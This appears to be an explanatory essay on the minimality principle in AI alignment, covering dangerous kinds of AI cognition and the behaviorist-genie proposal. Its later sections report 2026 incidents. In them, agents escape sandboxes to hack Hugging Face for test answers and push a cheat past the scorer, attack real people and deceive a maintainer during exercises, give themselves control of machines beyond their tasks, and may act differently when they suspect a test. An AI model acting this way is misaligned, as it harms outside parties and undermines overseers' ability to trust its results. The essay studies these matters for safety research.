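# Building AI systems without dangerous capabilities they do not need

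## What the principle says and where it comes from

The minimality principle is a proposed rule that the builders of a very capable AI system should have it achieve its purpose with as little dangerous thinking as the purpose allows. The rule belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build highly capable AI systems so that running them turns out well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described it in Arbital's *Minimality principle*, a wiki page of under 300 words, where he also called it the "Principle of Least Everything".

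Arbital was a website whose makers hoped it would succeed Wikipedia. Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others wrote many alignment articles for it between about 2015 and 2017, according to *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles* on the discussion forum LessWrong. The project ended in 2017, and the LessWrong team later worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to the forum, according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*. LessWrong's copy, *Minimality principle*, has the same text as the original and dates Yudkowsky's last edit to 19 October 2017.

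In those years MIRI still worked mainly on the technical problem of building such systems without catastrophe. MIRI (2025) dates that focus from 2000 to about 2022, and describes its work since then as raising an alarm about the race to superintelligent AI. The minimality principle comes from the earlier work and is advice for people who are going to build these systems.

### The ideas it assumes

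Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled definition. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition reproduced in lecture slides from the University of Central Florida (UCF). The Arbital pages instead emphasize the ability to follow cause and effect from one field into another. In the example from Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a chess move wins a game, which wins a tournament, and the prize money pays for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk. A chess program also plans many moves ahead, but only within the game. An AGI in this sense could learn many fields and plan across all of them.

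"Alignment" is a metaphor from rocketry, where whoever builds a rocket also has to aim it. Arbital's *AI alignment* treats aiming an AI system as part of building it, just as engineers treat keeping a bridge up as part of designing it and have no separate theory of "bridge safety". This is why minimality is a rule about the design of the system itself and only secondarily about the guards around it.

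The Arbital pages often treat an AI system as a search. Given the task of putting one strawberry on a plate, an example from Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle*, the system looks through the courses of action it can represent, predicts where each one leads, and carries out one that ends with a strawberry on the plate. In symbols, the system selects

$$\pi_k = \underset{\pi}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}[U_k \mid \pi]$$

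where a policy $\pi$ is a complete way of acting, $U_k$ is a numerical score for outcomes, and $\pi_k$ is the policy with the highest expected score. The formula describes how the system's behaviour looks from outside, and no programmer need have written such a search on purpose. A program trained to play Pong may contain no forecasts at all and simply repeat whatever won before. As long as the game stays the same, the search picture still predicts its moves fairly well.

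Seeing systems this way has an awkward consequence, which the field calls instrumental convergence. Suppose four very capable systems have unrelated goals: one makes paperclips, one makes diamonds, one keeps a button pressed for as long as possible, and one fills the galaxies with flourishing life. Their best plans would start out alike, because more matter and energy would help with each goal. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* takes this case from Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* and builds a rough definition on it. The definition covers all computer programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could be used to score outcomes, and the best policy that a realistic search could find for each. A class of policies $X$, such as "acquire resources", is instrumentally convergent if at least 90% of those best policies seem to fall inside it. The 90% figure is admittedly arbitrary,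 and people apply the test by intuition because nobody can enumerate the programs.

Avoiding shutdown is the other standard case. Alignment Forum's *You can't get the coffee if you're dead* takes its title from a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine sent for coffee fails if somebody switches it off, so a search for ways to deliver the coffee will favour plans in which the machine stays on, unless someone takes measures to prevent this. This applies only to a system that represents enough of its own situation to connect being off with the coffee not arriving.

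None of this requires a built-in urge for power or survival. People buy plane tickets because they want to get somewhere, not because they enjoy buying tickets. The claim covers most goals but allows exceptions, so a designer could in principle build a system that does not seek resources, though Arbital expects that to take deliberate work. A strategy counts as convergent only if no alternative outside its class serves most goals better. Being better than doing nothing is not enough, since a $20,000 plane ticket would get someone to San Francisco, but so would a $400 one. The same page placed the machine learning algorithms of 2016 below the level at which the effect should start to appear, but that judgement does not cover later algorithms.

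According to Arbital, a sufficiently capable general search for ways to fetch coffee would, by default, include a search for ways to prevent shutdown. The goal is harmless, and the danger comes from the breadth of the search. But most of an AGI's value would also come from that breadth, and Arbital warns that attempts to remove planning by consequences may run into an unresolvable trade-off between safety and usefulness. A designer who accepts both points cannot ban dangerous thinking outright and has to limit it instead, which is the purpose of the minimality principle.

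### Choosing the plan, and running it

The rule applies at two levels, one of which is the choice of plan. Among the plans that would do the job, the builders should choose the one that requires the smallest amount of dangerous cognition from the AI, meaning kinds of thinking that could do serious harm if misdirected. Yudkowsky contrasts this with the more obvious policy of choosing the plan with the fewest risky-looking physical actions.

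The two policies can disagree. Suppose a system could reach some goal either by designing and building a new kind of molecular machine, or by writing personal letters that persuade several hundred officials to cooperate. The machine is more alarming by ordinary standards, but writing letters that reliably change minds requires detailed models of the readers. A system that can model officials that well can probably model its own operators too, including what they would fail to notice. The engineering plan might not require any such models. This example does not come from Yudkowsky's page, but it follows an idea found in neighbouring pages. Arbital's *Principles in AI alignment* suggests that some plans large enough to matter may require mastery of engineering without much prediction of human beings. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* calls a system built for such plans a "behaviorist genie". It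 would understand matter well enough, perhaps, to invent nanotechnology, but would model human minds barely or not at all.

The other level concerns what happens inside the AI once it is running. Where a class of thought may be dangerous but occasionally necessary, the designers should make it occur as rarely as possible. Yudkowsky's example is asking how to reach a goal using strategies from every field at once. He would make this rare, visible to the programmers and subject to their permission, and keep routine work within a single field. MIRI had a similar research topic in the same year. *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) says that an optimizing process inside an AI is likely to create further processes with their own goals, and proposes limiting the ways such processes can arise.

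A design can follow the rule at one level and break it at the other. Builders might choose a plan that involves only engineering, but give it to a system that searches every field of knowledge each time it has to choose a bolt. Or they might carefully limit wide searches in a system whose task is to manage people all day, which would keep it doing the dangerous modelling constantly.

The wording is also imprecise. The shortest version of the rule, on Arbital's list of principles, calls for "the least amount of the least dangerous cognition", which covers both how much thinking is done and how dangerous that thinking is. Yudkowsky doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other, or give a unit for measuring either. The rule therefore doesn't settle whether a plan that needs months of mildly risky thought is better or worse than one that needs a single hour of something much more dangerous.

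### The first builder's situation

Yudkowsky wrote the rule for a particular emergency, in which one group is about to build the first AGI and others are close behind. He assumes that one of the other groups' systems will destroy the world "six months later" unless somebody prevents it. The first group therefore gains little by building something weak and harmless, because the next project will still bring the danger. Its system has to be able to do something drastic enough to prevent that, which these writers call a "pivotal act". On his account, any power beyond what the act requires adds danger, so the group should build a system with only that much power.

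MIRI (2017) set out the strategic thinking behind the minimality principle in a fundraising post, under the label "minimal aligned AGI". According to *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a follow-up to the post, at least two readers took this as "minimally aligned AGI" and concluded that MIRI wanted developers to do the bare minimum of safety work and then deploy. "Minimal" referred to the system's capabilities, not to the amount of alignment work. The capabilities should be just sufficient to end the period in which each new AGI project threatens catastrophe. The minimality principle invites the same misreading, but it too limits capabilities rather than alignment work.

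Yudkowsky's argument relies on the rivals and the deadline to show that the system must be highly capable and that waiting is not an option. The six-month figure seems to be an illustration, since he doesn't derive it. Someone who expects governments to restrain the later projects, or expects those projects to turn out safe, has no reason to think that the first AGI must do anything drastic. On that view, the system can be less capable, and not building it becomes an option again.

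The advice about method does not depend on any of this. A company that deploys a programming assistant can compare ways of doing the work by the kinds of thinking they require, and can make the riskier kinds rare inside the system. The assistant must still have at least the capabilities the job needs, including the ability to program.

Yudkowsky's premise that a marginally more powerful AI is marginally more dangerous carries over only partly to other AI systems. He makes the claim about building the first sufficiently advanced AI. It is much less plausible for a chess engine, which can become arbitrarily strong at chess while still planning only chess moves. The premise starts to apply somewhere between a chess engine and an AGI, as a system comes to plan across fields and represent its own situation, but Yudkowsky does not specify where on the page.

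### Related principles and proposals

Arbital's editors were sparing with the word "principle". Arbital reserves it for broad wishes about the whole AI that have already informed more than one specific design proposal and that more than one person thinks are good ideas. Three others stand beside minimality on its list:

- The non-adversarial principle is that builders should never construct a computation that tries to hurt them and then try to stop it.
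- The understandability principle is that builders are safer the more they understand of what goes on inside their AI, an idea so broad that LessWrong's *Understandability principle* admits it may verge on an "applause light", a statement that wins approval without telling anyone much.
- Separation from hyperexistential risk is the principle that a design should sit far from any design that could produce something worse than everyone's death. Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* derives from it that an early AGI should not contain a full description of human values, because a single reversed sign would turn that description into a target for the worst possible outcomes.

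The last of these uses a different argument to reach a conclusion similar to minimality's, that builders should leave something powerful out of the system.

Yudkowsky names three ideas that "inherit" from the minimality principle. Task-directed AGI is a system that carries out a series of limited orders from its users rather than pursuing long-term goals on its own. Taskishness is the property that makes an order limited. According to Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, a goal has this property if a bounded effort, in a bounded region and for a limited time, can satisfy it as fully as anything could. "Make as many paperclips as possible" lacks this property because more effort always yields more paperclips. Mild optimization means looking for an adequate solution and stopping once it is found.

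Arbital's *Limited AGI* traces a fourth idea, limited AGI, to both the minimality and the non-adversarial principles. A system with small jobs may need only small powers, so designers can leave some searches out altogether. The page also describes an obstacle for the whole approach. A general system has no separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, and both abilities may come from the same machinery, so designers can't simply make one strong and the other weak.

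"Inherit" probably describes a logical relationship more than a chronological one. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, was already writing about task-based systems in March 2016, nineteen months before the last edit of the minimality page. The date of the last edit does not show when he first had the idea, but this order would fit Arbital's rule that a wish is called a principle only after it has informed specific proposals.

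The page is a proposal. Yudkowsky argues in a few sentences from a scenario he assumes, works through one example, and offers no proof or experiment. He also does not explain how a designer would recognise dangerous kinds of thought other than the one in his example.

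## What makes a capability dangerous, and what makes it unnecessary

Builders who want to follow the minimality principle have to know which kinds of thinking to reduce and whether the job needs them. Calling a whole system "safe" or "too powerful" doesn't help much, because each label covers several properties that can vary separately.

### Capability, permission, disposition and cognition

Suppose a company uses a coding assistant to maintain its software. The assistant can find flaws in a program, including ones that would let an outsider take over the machine running it. This is a capability, something the system can do if somebody directs it to. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully showing it. An assistant may never have reported a flaw, perhaps because nobody has asked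 it to, and still be able to find one.

The company runs the assistant on a machine with no network connection, so the assistant lacks permission to touch anything outside. Permission is whatever the surrounding software and people let a system do. Security rules such as least privilege, which gives each component only the access its job requires, mainly limit permissions. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) calls the resources and opportunities open to a system "affordances". In its example, an AI with no means of sending email cannot use its ability to communicate by email.

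Disposition is what the system tends to do when it has both the capability and the permission. Two assistants with the same skill and the same isolation could write equally good code for years and still have different dispositions, which their past work might not reveal. If somebody connected them to a network, one would go on fixing bugs, while the other would use a flaw to enter a neighbouring server because it needed a file stored there.

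Cognition is the thinking a system does during a particular task. If a company asks an AI assistant to change the colour of a button, the assistant might simply edit the style sheet. Or it might first work out which weakness in the company's server would let it publish the change without review, then drop the idea. The button changes colour either way, but in the second case the assistant has done dangerous thinking. The minimality principle is about cognition. A system can't plan an attack that is beyond its capabilities, but a system capable of planning attacks may do so rarely or constantly.

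The four are also not fully separate. *The Loss of Control Playbook* raises the possibility that future systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more affordances. A capability would then produce a permission. And people later run the isolated assistant's code on connected machines, so its work reaches the network even though the assistant has no connection.

European regulation already uses most of this vocabulary. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online as the *Safety & Security Chapter*, has separate lists of risky capabilities, propensities (its word for dispositions) and affordances, but no list for cognition. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) comes closer to covering cognition by dividing tests of both capability and propensity into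 behavioural ones, which examine only outputs, and internal ones.

Researchers can roughly measure a model's disposition separately from its capability by giving it simulated access to a capability it lacks. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) gave models simulated tools for risky work in cybersecurity, self-proliferation, biosecurity and chemical security. Each task had a safe tool and a harmful one that would achieve the same result, with an explicit warning against the harmful one. Calls to the safe tool always returned errors, and the researchers added pressure such as deadlines or scarce resources. Under pressure, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful tool in 79.0% of cases. The rate for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the harmful tool had a harmless-sounding name, although its function and the warning stayed the same.

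These models are from 2025, and the test is hard because the safe route never works, so a model must either cross the line or fail. The figures are therefore a better guide to how models act under temptation than to how they act in everyday use. But Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability had little connection with its propensity score. So the company would learn very little about what the coding assistant would do with a network connection by testing how well it finds flaws.

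### Kinds of thinking that count as dangerous

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists potentially dangerous capabilities that evaluators should test for: cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research and unconstrained autonomy. A capability can belong on such a list for two reasons. Knowledge of pathogens is dangerous because somebody could use it to hurt people directly. A system's skill at deception is dangerous largely because it could fool the people who check it, making every other danger harder to catch. The literature around the minimality principle mostly concerns the second reason, and six kinds of thinking come up repeatedly.

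Detailed models of human minds would help a system predict what its operators will miss. A detailed enough simulation of a person might also be able to suffer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mistreating such simulations "mind crime".

**Models of other AIs.** If a system predicts a rival superintelligence in detail, and the rival expects to be predicted, the rival can choose its behaviour to influence the system. For example, it could commit itself to a threat. The builders would then have lost some of their control to a mind that may be far away or may not exist. A more ordinary risk is that several AI agents predict one another well enough to cooperate against their overseers. The EU code includes "colluding" in its list of propensities.

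**Cross-domain search**, Yudkowsky's own example, is hard to supervise because reviewers tend to look for the failures typical of a field. An engineer reviewing a bridge design checks the loads, and would not think to check whether the system has found a way to blackmail the planning officer. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* lists the ability to devise unforeseen real-world strategies as one sign that a system needs special safety methods.

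Self-modification can make a system more capable or remove one of its restrictions, and the tests its builders ran before the change no longer apply.

**Long-range planning.** The further ahead a system plans, the more incentive it has to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since a system that plans ten minutes ahead gains little from either. A system that plans a year ahead could also find a plan to accept correction now so that it can act freely later.

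**Awareness of being tested.** A system that recognises a test can behave differently during it, which makes test results for its other capabilities less reliable. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) sorts models' reasoning by whether they think somebody is testing what they can do or how safely they behave. The distinction matters because a model could hide a skill in the first kind of test and a disposition in the second. Even when a system doesn't recognise the test, the Singapore document concedes, current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

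The EU code's list of risky capabilities also includes using tools, learning new tasks and handling images and sound, all of which nearly every customer wants. So a capability's presence on such a list gives builders a reason to check whether the job needs it, but isn't enough reason to leave it out.

### The behaviorist genie

The most developed proposal for leaving out a whole kind of thinking is the behaviorist genie, an engineering AI that could model minds only through an approved class of simple models. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for a task-directed AI. "Behaviorist" refers to the psychology of B. F. Skinner's day, when talk about the inner details of people's minds was unfashionable among scientists. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* gives the design five aims:

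- to avoid mind crime when the system models humans
- to keep it from modelling distant superintelligences or alien civilizations
- to keep it from manipulating its programmers
- to avoid mind crime in its own internal processes
- to make self-improvement somewhat less accessible to it

A single restriction is appealing because it might serve all five. A system that can't represent a mind in detail can't simulate a suffering person, and would be a poor manipulator. It would also know less about how to build a better version of itself, because that partly requires knowledge about minds.

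There are two broad ways to build one. The more ambitious design is a cleanly built system, possibly one that modifies itself, which detects when a problem is about to require modelling a mind and sends it to a set of permitted models. The builders would need a "nonperson predicate", a test that certifies that a computation is not a person. It would have to never certify a computation that is a person, and still pass enough harmless computations for the system to work. The builders would have to apply it to both the system's hypotheses about the world and the programs the system runs or writes.

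They would also need a reliable way to tell when the system is modelling a human, or anything humans have even partly affected. This second category is large, since traffic, prices and the layout of a power grid all depend on what people decide. Excluding alien civilizations is easier. Nobody has seen any, so leaving them out shouldn't damage the rest of the system's model of the world.

The other design is a system that runs on algorithms its builders know and does not improve itself. Its builders would shape its full set of abilities by hand and give it little talent for modelling people. If human monitors approve each new subject before the system may think about it, they can leave "strategies for manipulating programmers" off the allowlist. The remaining task is to stop models of people from forming elsewhere in the system. According to Arbital, this would take a lot of vigilance. Its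 example is a system that tries to open a new human-modelling subject once per second, which would give the monitors 86,400 requests a day to check manually.

The restriction has serious drawbacks. It would block several obvious ways of teaching a system what people value, and even what a command means. Builders would still have to solve most of the other problems of a task-directed AI, including corrigibility, or accepting correction and shutdown. Arbital acknowledges that another kind of genie may turn out easier to build, but still counts the behaviorist genie as one of the few candidates for a restriction that would make an AI safer to build and leave it able to do something of great consequence.

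### Kumar and Garrabrant on human models

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) makes a more practical case for avoiding models of people. Kumar was then a research scientist at DeepMind and Garrabrant a research fellow at MIRI. Their main argument is that audits are more reliable when the system being audited has no such models. Suppose an AGI designs a mass transit system for a new city, and human experts inspect the design and like it. If the AGI knows nothing about people, the experts' approval is good evidence, because the easiest way for it to produce a design that looks good is to produce one that is good. If it has a detailed model of what experts approve of, it may have fitted the design to their approval instead.

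Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Say that 80% of the designs an AGI produces are good and that experts always approve a good one. If a bad design fools them 5% of the time, then

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{approved}) = \frac{0.8}{0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.05} \approx 0.99$$

If the system knows enough about the experts that a bad design fools them half the time, the probability that an approved design is good falls to about 0.89, so one approved design in nine is bad instead of about one in eighty. The experts are as careful as before, but their judgement is no longer independent of the design they are judging. Avoiding human models doesn't remove this effect completely, because builders who reject bad outputs and debug the system will gradually favour versions whose flaws they miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect that pressure to be weaker because it acts between versions of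 the system, not within each search.

Kumar and Garrabrant also consider programming mistakes, since a small design error could turn a system with a good psychological model of people into one that uses the model to manipulate them. A system that faithfully represents human values also gives outsiders something to threaten. And since people pursue goals, a system built to predict people is more likely to contain subsystems that pursue goals of their own, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this increase in risk is small.

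They weigh all this against the loss of usefulness. Even if a system without human models mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, it isn't clear how anyone would use it to bring about a good future. Fully explicit instructions tend to omit things people care about, and nobody knows how to turn a vague request into a correct specification without some model of the person who made it. Tasks also contain information about people. A transit system has to serve passengers, and even abstract puzzles carry traces of whoever wrote them.

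Kumar and Garrabrant don't claim their arguments are conclusive. They wanted more practical research on systems without human models, and suggested that an AI raised in a virtual world would be much less likely to acquire such models than one that learns from human text and video. Since then, developers have mostly done the opposite, training large language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Building a behaviorist genie would therefore require another kind of training, or a way to remove what a model has learned from that writing.

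### Two objections, and a reply

Paul Christiano, another Arbital contributor, commented under the Arbital article that the idea was too improbable to be worth thinking about until people ran out of more urgent problems. He would be shocked if people gave up so much effectiveness for safety. He thought this would happen only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed, and if the world was extremely well coordinated or a well-coordinated group had taken it over.

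He also doubted that the restriction makes the problem much easier. He found it hard to imagine that builders could more or less control an AI as long as it never thought about people, but would get into trouble once it did. To him, such a failure looked like "a super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause harm one way or another.

The strength of the objection about usefulness depends on the job. A sales assistant that knows nothing about people is worthless, but a system for designing alloys loses far less without that knowledge. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, is sceptical of the whole approach but still favours steering AI towards work such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. He said so in connection with a conversation with Garrabrant, published as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021).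 In Yudkowsky's emergency, the first group needs only one adequate plan and has no customers to please. But its rivals are six months behind, so Christiano's objection stands if the restriction delays development by more than six months.

Garrabrant gives the best reply to the charge of a deeper fault in that conversation. By then he based his case on what overseers can check. He thought that with good tools and perhaps twenty years of work, people might learn to tell whether a system is thinking about physics or about human beings. He saw no hope of their telling whether a superintelligence that is thinking about human beings is doing so honestly or in order to manipulate them. If all modelling of people is banned, overseers might be able to check whether the system complies. The builders in this picture suspect that the system may have a fault and want to be able to notice it, rather than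 trusting that the system is sound as long as it stays ignorant.

Shah mostly agreed that a system somewhat smarter than humans would be safer if it knew little about them, since it would need a model of people to betray them successfully. He didn't think this would hold for much more powerful systems. One with goals would have reason to acquire resources, and therefore to learn about the outside world, including the people in it, which it could do quickly. Garrabrant also didn't want to rely forever on systems that know little about people, and saw only a small but non-negligible chance that they could be enough to save the world. So Christiano's second objection holds against keeping systems ignorant of people as a lasting solution, but it is weaker against doing so as an extra margin of safety for a limited system over a limited time, which is closer to what Arbital proposed.

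### When a capability is unnecessary

Yudkowsky's page contains no definition of "necessary", but his rule has the form of a constrained choice. Let $D$ be the set of designs that the builders could actually produce, each together with the plan it would carry out. $Q(d)$ is how well design $d$ does the task, $q$ is the level that counts as good enough, and $R(d)$ is the total harm to expect from it. The builders should choose

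$$d^{*} = \underset{d \in D}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ R(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(d) \geq q$$

A capability is unnecessary for the task if $d^{*}$ lacks it. Under this rule, performance above $q$ does not justify any added risk, whereas in ordinary product design a better product can justify some. The result therefore depends heavily on who sets $q$. If a company demands the best coding assistant on the market, almost any skill becomes necessary. Which capabilities are necessary also changes with the state of the art, because a method that separates two skills for the first time adds new designs to $D$. $R(d)$ also assumes a common measure of danger, which Yudkowsky's page lacks, although builders can often tell which of two designs is more dangerous without one.

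A company may need a dangerous skill on only one day a year, for example to test its network each January with a real attempt to break in. It could use a single assistant that has the skill all year, or pair an ordinary assistant with a specialised system that it switches on only for the test. If both designs do the work well enough, the everyday assistant does not need the skill, even though the company does. If the danger grows in proportion to the time the skill is available, the second design reduces it by a factor of about 365. The reduction is much smaller if the main danger is that somebody steals the specialised system, or that it misbehaves during the test. A skill for emergencies is harder to separate in this way because nobody knows in advance when it will be needed.

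Repairing flaws and exploiting them are harder to separate. The assistant has to recognise a flaw to fix it, and it will often confirm the fix by writing an input that triggers the flaw. That input is also the beginning of an attack. If no available design can repair flaws without being able to exploit them, that ability is necessary, and the company has to rely on the assistant's permissions and disposition for safety.

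However, "exploiting flaws" is a broad label. Repairing a flaw may require an input that makes a program crash on a test machine. It doesn't require the ability to turn that crash into reliable control of somebody else's server, chain several attacks together or hide the traces. Builders should therefore identify the narrowest skill the job requires. Whether any training method can separate skills this precisely is an empirical question. The EU code encourages developers to try, for example by reducing biosecurity risks while preserving useful biomedical abilities. It acknowledges that this takes more technical effort than less precise methods.

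In the last case, a skill lowers one risk and raises another. A maintainer tells the coding assistant to "clear out the old logs", but the law requires the company to keep some of them. An assistant with no idea of what people usually mean may delete those records. One with a rich model of the maintainer will keep them, but might also be able to tell which reviewer stops reading carefully on a Friday afternoon. Since $R(d)$ includes both kinds of harm, a design with fewer abilities is not automatically safer. Some understanding of users can be necessary even where an assistant could technically do the job without it.

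As a compromise, Arbital's article suggests allowing the system a model of its programmers that captures some of their intentions but isn't good enough for manipulating them. Kumar and Garrabrant, by contrast, argue that builders should decide early whether modelling people is a good idea, and then do it either very well or not at all. On their view, a half-accurate model of people could be worse than either extreme, and gradually cutting a system's understanding of its users might increase the danger before reducing it. The compromise looks most plausible for narrow work such as the coding assistant's, where what users mean depends largely on software and record-keeping rules and very little on how a particular person was feeling.

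## The argument for leaving capabilities out

Yudkowsky rests the minimality principle on one general claim, that a slightly more powerful first AGI is slightly more dangerous. That is too coarse to tell a company whether its coding assistant should be able to break into servers. A version that people can test piece by piece has four premises:

- The system, or somebody using it, could misuse the capability.
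- Nobody can yet verify that the system's dispositions are safe.
- A capability that the task doesn't need adds danger without helping.
- The builders can leave it out at an acceptable cost.

If all of these premises hold, the builders should leave the capability out. The argument depends most on the premise about verification, because a company that could prove its assistant would never attack anybody, no matter who asked, would gain little by also making it unable to. The premise that little is lost by leaving the capability out fails for any capability that training can't separate from the skills the job needs.

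People can clearly misuse an AI system's dangerous capabilities. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) mentions an AI-powered hack after which some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions were down for days. Misuse by the system itself was harder to document until 2026, when developers and government testers caught several models doing it.

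### Models going beyond their tasks

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In a technical report the next month, OpenAI explained that it had been measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could write working attacks on flawed software. The agents ran in sandboxes, sealed environments meant to keep them off the internet. Some got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and searched for them there.

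Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated the hack on a shared message board that nobody had approved. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) put the number of agents at about 1,200. Within four hours, the agents had a cheat that worked across the whole test, and they then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

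OpenAI ran the test without the filters, standing instructions and automatic review that surround its public models. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever answered correctly, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Fortune (2026) reported that a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". When OpenAI later reran the test with the instructions and software it uses in production, the tendency to attack outside systems could fall by a factor of more than 100.

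The incident is also an awkward example of an *unneeded* capability, because hacking was the assignment. OpenAI's report contains two less famous cases that fit the argument better. In May an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to online files, which it couldn't download because it had no internet access. It tried and failed to get online by breaking into a server that supplied software packages. Another agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a site whose interface offered no way to set one. It gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. Neither task requires the ability to take over a computer. An agent without that ability would have had to leave the spreadsheet unfinished or report that the files were missing.

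Later in July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident. Its staff had given agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with live internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs by seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

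These fractions are not reliable rates. One agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced one another. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. It had also misconfigured the prompt in some runs, so the agent wrongly believed there was no solution within the rules. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but AISI acknowledged that it hadn't specifically told the agents to keep their internet use away from other people. The software developer Simon Willison thought the outcome "entirely unsurprising" with open internet access and no classifiers, and was more surprised by the lack of network restrictions. Some agents strayed even when they had the instructions they needed to finish properly, so bad prompts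 don't explain every case.

AISI then built a simulation of the same kind of situation and ran it on GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released the model. It counted how often a model completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise. Such an attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra often sent a request for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI used stricter wording that limited the exercise to a list of local systems.

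The test used no live systems, and the classifiers were off again. Each model also received a summary of earlier failed attempts, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, so the legitimate route already looked closed when the test began. The 29.2% is therefore a rate under temptation and would be far too high as an estimate for everyday work. AISI worried most that Astra might have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it.

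By December the same models could do more. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took control of AISI's most heavily defended simulated company network in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The safeguards were off and no human defenders were watching. Breaking in was the assigned task, so the result doesn't show whether these models stay within their limits, but it does mean we should expect more damage if they don't.

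### Whether anyone can verify a disposition

OpenAI and AISI ranked the same two models in opposite order. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in a simulation of 54,218 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. In AISI's simulation, Astra completed unauthorised attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

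Both results could be correct. One model might behave better than another on ordinary coding but worse when a hacking exercise has gone badly, so no single test would show which has the safer disposition. A company would have to know in advance which situations its assistant would face. Even the favourable figure for Astra is about one serious flag per 1,600 tasks, so a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a week could expect about six flags, some of them perhaps false alarms.

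Asking the model doesn't settle the matter either. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated AISI's July exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall when the researchers edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

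Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Its successors did better, but the two organisations disagreed over whether training had improved them or they had detected that they were being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has proposed independent investigations that would try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, though METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

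Developers can still collect reassuring evidence. After models broke into real organisations during some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the company had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. This is useful evidence of how often things had gone badly wrong in those transcripts, but it can't rule out a disposition that no situation in them brought out. The premise that nobody can verify dispositions therefore seems to hold for the models of 2026, though it could become false if the methods improve.

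### How risk adds up over many uses

By the definition of necessity used earlier, an unneeded capability doesn't help builders reach the standard they have set. How much danger it adds depends partly on how often the system uses it. Take Yudkowsky's example of a dangerous event, a search for strategies across every field, and suppose that each search has a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster in $n$ searches is

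$$P_{\text{independent}}(n) = 1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

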